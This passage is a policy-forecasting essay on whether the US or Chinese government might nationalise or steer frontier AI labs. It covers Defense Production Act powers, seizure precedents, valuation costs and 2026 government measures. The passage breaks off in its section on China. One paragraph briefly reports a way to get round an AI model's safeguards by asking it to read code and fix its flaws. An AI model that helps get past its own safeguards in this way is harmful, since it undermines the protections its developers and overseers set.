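Discussions of a takeover usually start with the Defense Production Act (DPA). Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, jokes that a truly socialist president should read it carefully. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, written when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act in February 2026, finds that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands.

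The president's best-established power is to make a company fill defence orders before other customers' orders. A lab would therefore have to serve the government first if it ordered a model the lab already sells. This would not give the government shares in the lab or any say over its next training run.

The Act also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. That could in theory cover a training run. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when they used it to ration metals such as copper. Lawyers also disagree about whether an order can cover something the company doesn't already supply, and federal regulations allow a company to refuse such an order by default. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous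 wording, as the Supreme Court showed when it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

By that reasoning, an order for access to an existing model is fairly safe legally. An order for the weights is more doubtful, because labs usually sell access and keep the weights. An order to train a new system to the government's specification is more doubtful still, although the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. If the order also required the lab to remove a model's safety training, the company could argue that this forced it to express values it rejects, in breach of the First Amendment.

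Congress may narrow these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, approved 41–0 by a House committee, that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would limit the president only modestly, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

The original Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it expire in 1953. The rest of the Act is also temporary. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap bill that became law in September, keeps the DPA in force only until 11 December 2026. Inside Government Contracts reported that when most of the Act lapsed in late 2025, a mining company announced it would have to delay a planned sale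 of 10% of its shares to the government.

The DPA might help a voluntary project more than a hostile one. It lets the government set up agreements between companies and gives the participating companies some protection from antitrust law. Rival labs would need that protection if they pooled their research. The participants in the IAPS workshop thought a consortium of this kind was the most likely form of state project.

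### Powers that only say no

Export controls can keep a model away from foreigners, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models covered the company's own foreign employees. A similar order aimed at an unfinished model could stop a training run that depended on foreign researchers, but it couldn't make the company start a run or give the government a copy of the model. An export order and a DPA order for the weights might together come close to meeting both conditions for a state project without a seizure, if the courts allowed the DPA order.

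Emergency economic powers are less useful. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, so he might freeze a foreign fund's shares in a lab. But he can confiscate property under the Act only if it is foreign-owned and the United States is under attack or engaged in armed hostilities, so he could not use the Act to acquire an American company.

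### Seizing the business

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman faced a nationwide steel strike and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run them for the government. Eight weeks later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful, because no statute authorised it and Congress had refused to grant a similar power in 1947.

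The decision was 6–3. Justice Black, who wrote the main opinion, noted that two statutes let the president take property, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. The government had complained that the procedure under one of them, the DPA, was "much too cumbersome". The DPA's requisition power no longer exists.

The other statute, from 1948, is still in force as the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses, he may take immediate possession of its plant and run it, for a fair rental. This is the closest thing to a standing takeover power, but it fits an AI lab badly:

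- A lab could argue that a model is neither an article nor a material, or that Congress never authorised its purchase exclusively for the armed forces.
- For any order above $25 million, the president must notify two committees of Congress and wait 60 days. Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 reached that sum in less than six hours. (The law also allowed either house to veto the order, but the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.)
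- He may seize only the facilities of the company that refused. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so he might gain an office building and a legal dispute over the servers. To take a data centre, he would need to place a separate order with the cloud company, which would then have to refuse as well.

Some of these limits don't apply during war or when war is imminent. Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the president can then seize a plant that could make "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses an order, without a 60-day wait. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore give the president powers that a secret jump in the speed of AI research would not.

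Courts would still look closely at the wording of the statute the government relied on. In December 1944 President Roosevelt sent the Army to run Montgomery Ward's facilities under a wartime act on labour disputes. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the act covered producers and not a retailer. The Army stayed in charge during the appeal, and a higher court sided with the government. An AI lab could likewise win in the trial court and not regain control of its business while the government appealed.

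Congress can authorise far more than a president can do alone. A 1916 law allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime, and President Wilson used it in December 1917 to take control of the railways. His administration set wages and rates, pooled locomotives and sent freight over whichever company's line was quickest. In March 1918 Congress fixed the owners' compensation at their average operating income over three earlier years. The owners kept their shares and got the railways back in 1920.

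A similar law for frontier labs would give the state control of training without having to buy the labs. Congress hasn't passed one, although The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. A failed bill could weaken the president's position. In his concurrence in the steel case, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and a recent refusal to pass such a bill would be good evidence of that will.

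### The price

Eminent domain is the state's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the state to pay "just compensation", normally the market price. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half of the labs' stock without payment would plainly violate the clause, even if Congress called it a tax. The Supreme Court has found a taking even when New York only required a landlord to accept a cable box on her roof. So Ackerman's demand that the owners get nothing would probably fail in court.

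The government might also have to pay a lab for taking a copy of its model. Lawfare reports that it isn't clear whether the Takings Clause protects intellectual property, and that patents may fall outside it. But labs keep their weights and training methods secret instead of patenting them, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the clause.

Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). By the autumn, investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The table compares both valuations with total federal spending, which was about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year.

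| Arrangement | Cost at the February valuation | Cost at $1.5 trillion | Share of a year's federal spending at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy all of Anthropic | $380 billion | $1,500 billion | 21% |
| Buy just over half | $190 billion | $750 billion | 11% |
| Buy a tenth | $38 billion | $150 billion | 2% |
| Contract that covers a year of its computing costs | About $40 billion | About $40 billion | 0.6% |

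The contract estimate assumes that those costs stay at their third-quarter rate, which is probably too low. Even so, buying the company would cost far more than a contract. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would buy 2% of Anthropic at the higher price, or pay for about nine months of its computing.

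The government would need several times as much money to buy the leading labs and merge them. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies, which would have to sell them or be bought too.

A majority stake might not give the government control. At Anthropic, for example, a trust can choose most of the directors, so the government could pay $750 billion and still be outvoted on the board. By contrast, the government paid nothing for its golden share in U.S. Steel, though Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) calls how the government got it an abuse of presidential authority.

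The government would pay less to rent a seized lab than to buy it. The railway formula would give Anthropic's owners almost nothing, because the company made an operating loss in the third quarter. A court would probably require a higher rent, but running the lab would cost more than the rent. Anthropic's commitments due by September 2027 are more than twice the DPA request.

Governments can avoid much of this by pressuring owners into a nominally voluntary offer of a stake or a veto. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, regulatory pressure and subsidies, which the Trump administration has used to acquire stakes, are also open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. But the company best placed to sue has usually just agreed to the deal, and may still need permits or contracts from the government.

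### People who can leave

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, which contains the DPA's main power, excludes "contracts of employment". The government might commandeer a lab's services, but it couldn't use that power to force a researcher to work. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would also be an obstacle.

The most detailed account of why this matters is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. Much of a lab's success depends on knowledge that its staff have never written down. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, care about the lab's mission and can easily join a rival, since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still didn't catch up with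 the top labs.

The post describes an imaginary lab under growing federal pressure. At first nobody quits, but employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and the model the government ordered takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, investors get scared, and the government has to rescue the company in exchange for board seats. By the time officials control the company, the best models are being made elsewhere.

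This thought experiment assumes that rivals stay free to hire the people who leave. If the government took over all the leading American labs at once, a researcher who wanted to keep doing frontier work would have to stay, move abroad or start a company.

Non-citizens can't normally get a full security clearance, so a classified project would have to exclude many of the company's foreign staff, arrange exceptions or keep part of the work unclassified. The government could also try to keep foreign staff by quickly renewing the visas of those who join an approved project. jhallard warns that threatening researchers' right to work might do more damage than seizing equipment.

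Moving everything to a government laboratory would be slower still. The largest AI machine planned for the national laboratories is about half the size of the cluster xAI was running in 2025. Ordinary federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year. The contractors who run most of the national laboratories can pay more, but are unlikely to match what Meta offered.

New chips could take months or years to obtain. Reassigning existing data centres would be faster, and jhallard thinks it could take weeks if the receiving lab was able to use them. The labs' dependence on cloud companies is therefore an obstacle to seizing one lab, even though, as described earlier, it makes all of the labs easier to influence.

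### In an emergency

All these obstacles might matter only in peacetime. On this view, in a real crisis courts would defer to the president, Congress would fund the takeover and most of the staff would stay.

The claim that the government could afford to buy an AI lab is the most convincing. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue for the banks, but share prices plunged and the House passed a revised version four days later. A frightened Congress could also fund the purchase of a lab, although seizing the lab and paying its owners rent, or giving it a large contract, would probably be easier to defend to voters.

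The courts' record is mixed. The steel case counts against this argument because the president lost even though the country was at war. But the government held the mills for most of the eight weeks before it lost, and a model is easier to keep than a steel mill. If officials seized a lab and copied its weights on the first day, a court might later order them to return the company and delete the copy, but it couldn't make them forget what they had learned or easily undo a successor they had already begun to train. A lab would therefore ask for an emergency order immediately. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days, so the outcome might depend on whether a judge acted before the copying was finished.

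Whether the staff stayed would depend on the kind of crisis. Many refugees joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and American researchers might feel something similar if Chinese agents had just stolen a lab's best model. They would be less willing to stay if the crisis began with a dispute between their employer and the president over domestic surveillance. After the steel seizure, the same managers kept running the mills. A government that likewise left a lab's leaders in place and changed little about the daily work could probably keep most people for several months.

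The staff's bargaining power may also shrink. jhallard concedes that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but says that one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research looks more like a defence contractor. He or she suggests that the government may simply wait for this to happen, and calls this "nationalization by patience". On this view, a takeover would be easiest in practice just as AI became able to do the lab's research. By then, however, a private lab might be only months from superintelligence, which would leave the government little time to act.

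### How much should this move a forecast?

Some forms of takeover look close to impossible without new legislation. A president acting alone can't make a lab public property, and even Congress can't do so without paying the owners. The government could in principle buy several labs at current prices, but this would be so much more expensive than the alternatives that it deserves almost no probability.

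Most of the other obstacles only cause delay. Congress could pass a railway-style law within weeks if it were frightened enough. A government laboratory could catch up on computing power by taking over private data centres, but recruiting a research team would take longer. The law poses little obstacle to a contract or consortium that the labs accept, even one that gives officials control of training and a copy of the model.

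The workshop put the probability of a US-led project at 34%, of which nationalisation, legal compulsion and government labs account for only 11 percentage points. Someone who ruled out all three would still put it at about 23%, or somewhat less if she thought the labs would agree to a consortium or contract only under threat.

The participants presumably took the obvious obstacles into account, so subtracting them all again would be double-counting. But two obstacles have grown since the workshop's report appeared in May 2025. Buying Anthropic would now cost more than twenty times its March 2025 value of $61.5 billion, and the tariff ruling has made it riskier to rely on broad readings of old emergency laws. If these changes halve the 11 percentage points for coercion and government labs, the estimate falls from 34% to about 28%.

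Most of those five or six points should go to soft nationalisation. The government can win concessions with a threat that might fail in court, because a lab may prefer a permit requirement or a federal monitor to a long legal fight. Rozenshtein argues that the Pentagon needed only a credible threat to change a company's behaviour. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, however, some of the points should go to lab-led development, because concessions take time to negotiate and enforce.

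Before the US government took over the railways in 1917, the 1916 law that let the president take control of transport in wartime was better evidence of a possible takeover than who owned the railways' shares. Likewise, if Congress passed a standby law that let the president take control of frontier training in an emergency, the probability of a state project should rise by more than the five or six points given above, even if no official had yet used the law.

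## What the US government did to AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration tried out several of these powers on AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Even forecasters who agree about what happened interpret it differently. Some see the first steps towards a state project, others think the country is settling into soft control, and a third group sees improvised reactions that reveal little about who will build superintelligence. To decide between these views, it helps to ask whether a company could refuse each measure, how long the measure lasted, and whether it affected training or only release.

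### A stake in Intel and a quarrel with Anthropic

The usual precedent for a government stake in an AI lab is the passive stake in Intel that the administration negotiated in August 2025. TBPN Digest (2026) describes this stake, and one in the mining company MP Materials, as closer to "a grant with upside" than to nationalisation. If the government took similar stakes in the AI labs, the labs would still lead development.

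The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was much more about control. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic already supplied its model Claude for classified work but refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to a supplier setting such limits. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company.

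President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. *Mantic Monday* explains that Hegseth's ban could have left Anthropic without the computers it needed to remain a frontier lab. Anthropic trains and runs its models mostly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of the three have military contracts.

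Anthropic read the law much more narrowly. In its view, the label only stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the lawyers who commented mostly agreed. On that reading, Anthropic stood to lose government contracts worth about 5% of its business and perhaps another 5% from contractors. Traders gave the label only a 28% chance of lasting. Hegseth had weakened his case by saying that the government would keep using Claude for six months and by signing a very similar contract with OpenAI.

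Investors soon stopped worrying too. A market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within days. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the company was valued at $1.3 trillion when it listed in November.

Anthropic kept its owners and its computing power, and gave up a customer rather than drop its two limits, which fits lab-led development. Hegseth's version of the label would have been different, because a lab that could lose its data centres by refusing a demand isn't free to refuse. A court ruling for either side would settle whether the Pentagon may blacklist an American supplier, but not whether officials may direct a training run.

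### The June order and memorandum

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Accounts differ on whether the order requires labs to show the government their models before release, but its text is clear.

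The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, also concludes that the order encourages early access without requiring it.

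The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch, so officials could see a model earlier than most summaries suggest. The sentence about licensing applies only to its own section of the order, so it doesn't stop another department from restricting a model under a different law, as one did ten days later.

The order may be less voluntary in practice than its text suggests. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around big launches. Formally, though, the labs kept every decision about training and release, so the order fits lab-led development.

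Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) doesn't name Anthropic, but it addresses the issue in that dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Exceptions can last no more than a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

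A company can still refuse these terms and lose its government business. Anthropic could have tolerated that loss at the time of the Pentagon dispute. A lab that earned half its revenue from the military would find it much harder to refuse, so whether the same clause amounts to soft nationalisation or an ordinary condition of sale could depend on how much a company relies on government revenue.

NSPM-11 contains some elements of a state project. The memorandum calls for a plan to build high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". It also lets agencies develop AI themselves where commercial products are inadequate, offer special pay to technical recruits, and set up a reserve of outside experts.

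However, the facilities depend on money from Congress, and the default is to adapt commercial or open-source AI. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy from several. Merging the leading labs would create such a dependency. The memorandum offers help with vetting staff and guarding data centres only to "willing" companies. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy, but it suggests that the government will be a demanding customer with several suppliers.

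### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from accessing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department issued the order using export controls meant to protect national security. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

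The letter didn't explain the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic argued that no frontier lab could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

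Anthropic had worked with the US government to test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this didn't protect the company from a ban afterwards. Other labs may conclude that they gain little from giving officials early access. Or they may decide to consult officials even more closely before every launch, which would give the government influence over releases without any new law.

In the week before the controls ended, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government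 also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

This was the clearest case of soft control in the two years. Anthropic couldn't legally refuse the directive, which affected its sales and determined which of its employees could use the models. But Anthropic kept its shares, its weights and all its other models. Its American staff could presumably keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for research, including on their successors. The directive didn't mention training, and it lasted less than three weeks.

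### Talk of shares

In June Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading labs, and by July OpenAI had offered a 5% stake in itself. Roytburg (2026) describes the original bargain behind the American AI boom, in which investors would take the risk, companies would own the gains at first, and the government would regulate afterwards. A public stake would change that bargain by giving the government part of the gains.

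Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a 50% tax payable in stock that would give the government voting shares and board seats. *What AI nationalization could really look like* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, who finds an outright purchase implausible because of the cost and the likely damage to the labs. But according to Claw Times, he told The Atlantic that some form of nationalisation might become imperative if a handful of AI companies came to run most of the economy.

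A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $65 billion at the valuation of its stock listing. But none of these proposals appears to have become a completed deal, so the labs have lost nothing yet and still lead development. Only one of them, Sanders's bill, would give the government a vote on what a lab trains.

### A task force with a deadline

On 4 October, five days after the voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump hadn't said what powers it would have.

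The Super Intelligence Force began as a way to carry out the accord. Clayton could let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). But by mid-October the Force had started a 120-day programme of work and told the labs to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In early December the Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

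The September accord left audits to the companies' own boards. Within about ten weeks, the administration wanted outside auditors and was asking for incident reports itself. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement. The Force seems to have moved in that direction.

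It is unclear what a lab would lose by ignoring the Force. If it would lose nothing, these are requests from a customer and development is still lab-led. If the government would put export controls on the next model of a company that missed the deadline, the auditors would be compulsory in practice, though the labs would still decide what to train.

### The reported pause in code-breaking research

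In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Barrett reported that the agency disputes it. VandeHei adds that the labs and the administration had been talking privately since the summer.

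Even if the request was real, the labs may have had their own reasons to stop. Faisal cites a report that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff not to use the company's AI on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been responding to the NSA or may have reached the same conclusion independently. If he acted independently, the episode is weak evidence that the government can make a lab drop a line of research.

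VandeHei also writes, almost in passing, that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may account for some of these models. If there were others, officials have been running the kind of preclearance that the June order said it didn't authorise. Companies would still own and train their models but couldn't release them freely. This would be stronger evidence of soft control than anything the administration has announced, but the claim rests on one journalist's account and needs corroboration.

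### A new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Three bills on frontier AI were circulating by early December: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release. They say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so they too seem to think that the labs' cooperation isn't entirely voluntary.

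A law along these lines would be much more durable than a task force or an export directive, since a later president couldn't cancel it alone. It would still be soft nationalisation at most, because the design the three bills share lets the government block dangerous models but doesn't give it a model of its own. The veto mostly covers release, although Trahan's revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. A regulator that took this category seriously would have to examine how labs use models internally.

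The new majority can't enact any of this alone, because Trump could veto a bill and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. His administration has so far preferred arrangements that it can change at short notice.

### Testing December 2026 against Manifold's checklist

The table applies Manifold's conditions for soft nationalisation to the situation in December 2026. To qualify, a company has to meet at least one condition in two of the three categories.

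| Category | Condition | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight | No | The government offers security help, but only to willing companies |
| Management | Two or more voting directors appointed by the government | No | OpenAI's offer was for shares, and Sanders's bill hasn't passed |
| Management | Federal approval of executives | No | None of the measures covers appointments |
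| Operations | Licences for large training runs or permits for computing | No | The June order disclaims licensing |
| Operations | Approval of certain customers | Arguable | In force for two Anthropic models in June, then lifted |
| Operations | Security clearances for some researchers | No | The NSA reportedly asked for a small team, not for a general clearance rule |
| Operations | Cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's norm | Arguable | Anthropic accepted security commitments to get its models back |
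| Operations | Compulsory sharing of research before publication | No | Labs told officials about their work on encryption, apparently by choice |
| Finance | Special shares with a veto, or over 25% of the votes | No | OpenAI offered 5% |
| Finance | Profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing | No | Only proposals so far |

Some commentators disagree because they count looser ties. Claw Times calls soft nationalisation "current policy", citing retired NSA director Paul Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board and OpenAI's promise to send engineers to work alongside the military. Neither would meet Manifold's criteria, because OpenAI chose Nakasone itself and its engineers would go to the government rather than officials coming to the lab.

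Two categories are clearly unmet, and only operations is in doubt. Under the rules, the conditions must "occur" by January 2030, so a strict judge might count the approval of customers even though it lasted less than three weeks. But the market would still require a second category, and the natural reading is that both must hold at the same time.

The checklist also gives some odd results. Sanders's bill would probably satisfy both management and finance, even if the government's directors never interfered with a training run. MONITOR would satisfy operations at most, even though officials could use it to keep any advanced model off the market. The Manifold price therefore doesn't measure the chance that the state gains a veto over dangerous models.

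These events hardly changed the Manifold price, which was 78% in September 2025 and 79% in June 2026. The question had only 12 forecasters.

### Testing it against the definition of a state project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sets a stricter test, and the government doesn't meet its first condition, which is authority over training. As of December 2026, no official had acknowledged having authority over a frontier lab's training run. The export directive could have disrupted a run that relied on foreign staff, and the NSA's reported request could have closed down one area of research. But being able to make training harder doesn't give an official authority over whether it happens. If the government had this authority, it would presumably have used it, or at least mentioned it, when labs reported unexpectedly fast progress on breaking encryption.

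The government is closer to meeting the second condition, acquiring the finished model, at least for systems the military buys. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. If a supplier can't switch off or change a system without permission, as NSPM-11 requires, the government has something close to its own copy for those purposes. Pre-release access under the June order is much weaker. It lasts at most 30 days and restricts use and disclosure, so officials can test a model but can't deploy it as they like.

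Both conditions have to hold for the system that matters. A contract for last year's model doesn't cover the one a lab is training now, and the lab may never sell its best research system. So if a lab had reached AIR-10 in December 2026, the project would have been private by this definition, despite the government's actions.

### Step, settlement or noise

These events are little evidence that a state project has begun. In two years the government acquired no power over training, and its purchasing policy favours competition between labs. The facilities, the recruits and the intelligence agencies' growing role could be preparations, as a defender of Aschenbrenner might argue, and nobody would announce the rest of the project. But all three would also be useful to a government that only wanted to buy and test AI.

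The government's actions were inconsistent enough that they may be noise rather than a consistent policy. The administration told agencies to drop Anthropic's technology, but within months the government was helping to test the company's next model and reportedly using another in intelligence work. It also withdrew an executive order and then issued a slightly different one. Its two harshest measures, the supply-chain label and the export directive, both applied to Anthropic, while OpenAI got a contract similar to the one the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over. This looks partly like a feud, but policy and personal hostility are hard to separate because Anthropic also had the model that worried officials most.

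However, the requests have kept growing since the summer and now go to every frontier lab. In June, The Cairo Review predicted that the Fable 5 dispute would strengthen the case for formal reviews and mandatory reporting. Six months later, the government wants incident reports and outside auditors, and bills in Congress would make approval compulsory. The prediction was right about the direction, but it is too early to call the result a settled form of soft control, because the labs could still refuse most of the requests without breaking any law officials have cited.

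The next few months should make this clearer. The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and the Force's 120 days end around mid-February 2027. If a lab ignores the deadline and nothing happens to it, the Force is probably just another voluntary channel, but if the lab loses chips, contracts or permission to release a model, compliance will have become compulsory without a vote in Congress.

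## Whether China or an alliance would centralise

The workshop's 34% applies only if AIR-10 first appears in the United States. The chance that any government will run the decisive project also depends on how likely the first system is to come from another country, which in practice means China, and how likely the state would be to be in charge of it there.

A question about the whole world could also mean either who controls the first transformative system, wherever somebody builds it, or whether at least one government will have started a centralised project by then. A Chinese project that finished second would count only in the latter case.

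### Steering instead of seizure

Chinese officials can already influence a private AI lab through Communist Party channels, security reviews, data rules, model registration, state contracts and access to computing. If they want a lab to drop a project, they might delay a registration or give the lab's computing time to a competitor, so they would gain little by owning it. The Cairo Review therefore prefers the term "state steering" to nationalisation. People in Washington often assume that Beijing could nationalise its AI labs overnight, which the Review calls partly true but mostly misleading.

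Seizing the leading Chinese labs could also do a lot of damage, because they depend on young engineers, contact with researchers abroad, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalised lab that lost its best people and answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The Review suggests that Beijing knows this, since official plans stress pay, recruitment and support for private firms. Researchers have other options. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, but this figure doesn't show how many work there.

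Chinese labs arguably meet the lower boundary for soft nationalisation suggested earlier, since a lab that refused an official request could lose its computing power or its permission to operate. But steering labs this way falls short of running a centralised state project. Similarly, officials could probably get a copy of a model by asking, but they haven't acquired it until they do. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the state has gone further, because officials might give instructions that never become public.

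### Chinese labs in 2026

DeepSeek's recent history fits this account fairly well. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL backed its latest funding round, worth $15 billion. According to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang kept control and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI. A government about to take over the lab would have had little reason to let its founder strengthen his position.

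State money is nevertheless common in the industry. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These figures cover the whole market, not just AI. As with Intel, a state shareholder doesn't necessarily control the company.

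The state's role is clearest in computing. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". A programme launched in 2022 moves computing to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, and both state and private companies compete to build and use the data centres. Officials also steer state-linked data centres towards Chinese chips, although imported ones still dominate at the high end. The firms compete hard for customers. Lin (2026) calls this competition brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, and a single national project would end much of it.

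In 2026 Beijing tightened its control mainly over what leaves the country. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, and DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, did so within a week, according to a state-media account, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). AsiaOne also reports that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Like the American rules, none of these measures puts an official in charge of a training run.

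Chinese labs also work less closely with the armed forces than one might expect. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA.

American companies' models still lead China's, though by only a few months on the estimate given earlier, partly because US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. This gap makes China less likely to build the first transformative system. But the chip shortage gives Beijing a stronger reason to centralise, because a country with few advanced chips loses more by dividing them among competing labs.

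### What a shock could change

The case for expecting a Chinese state project is that steering is a peacetime policy. The Cairo Review itself lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

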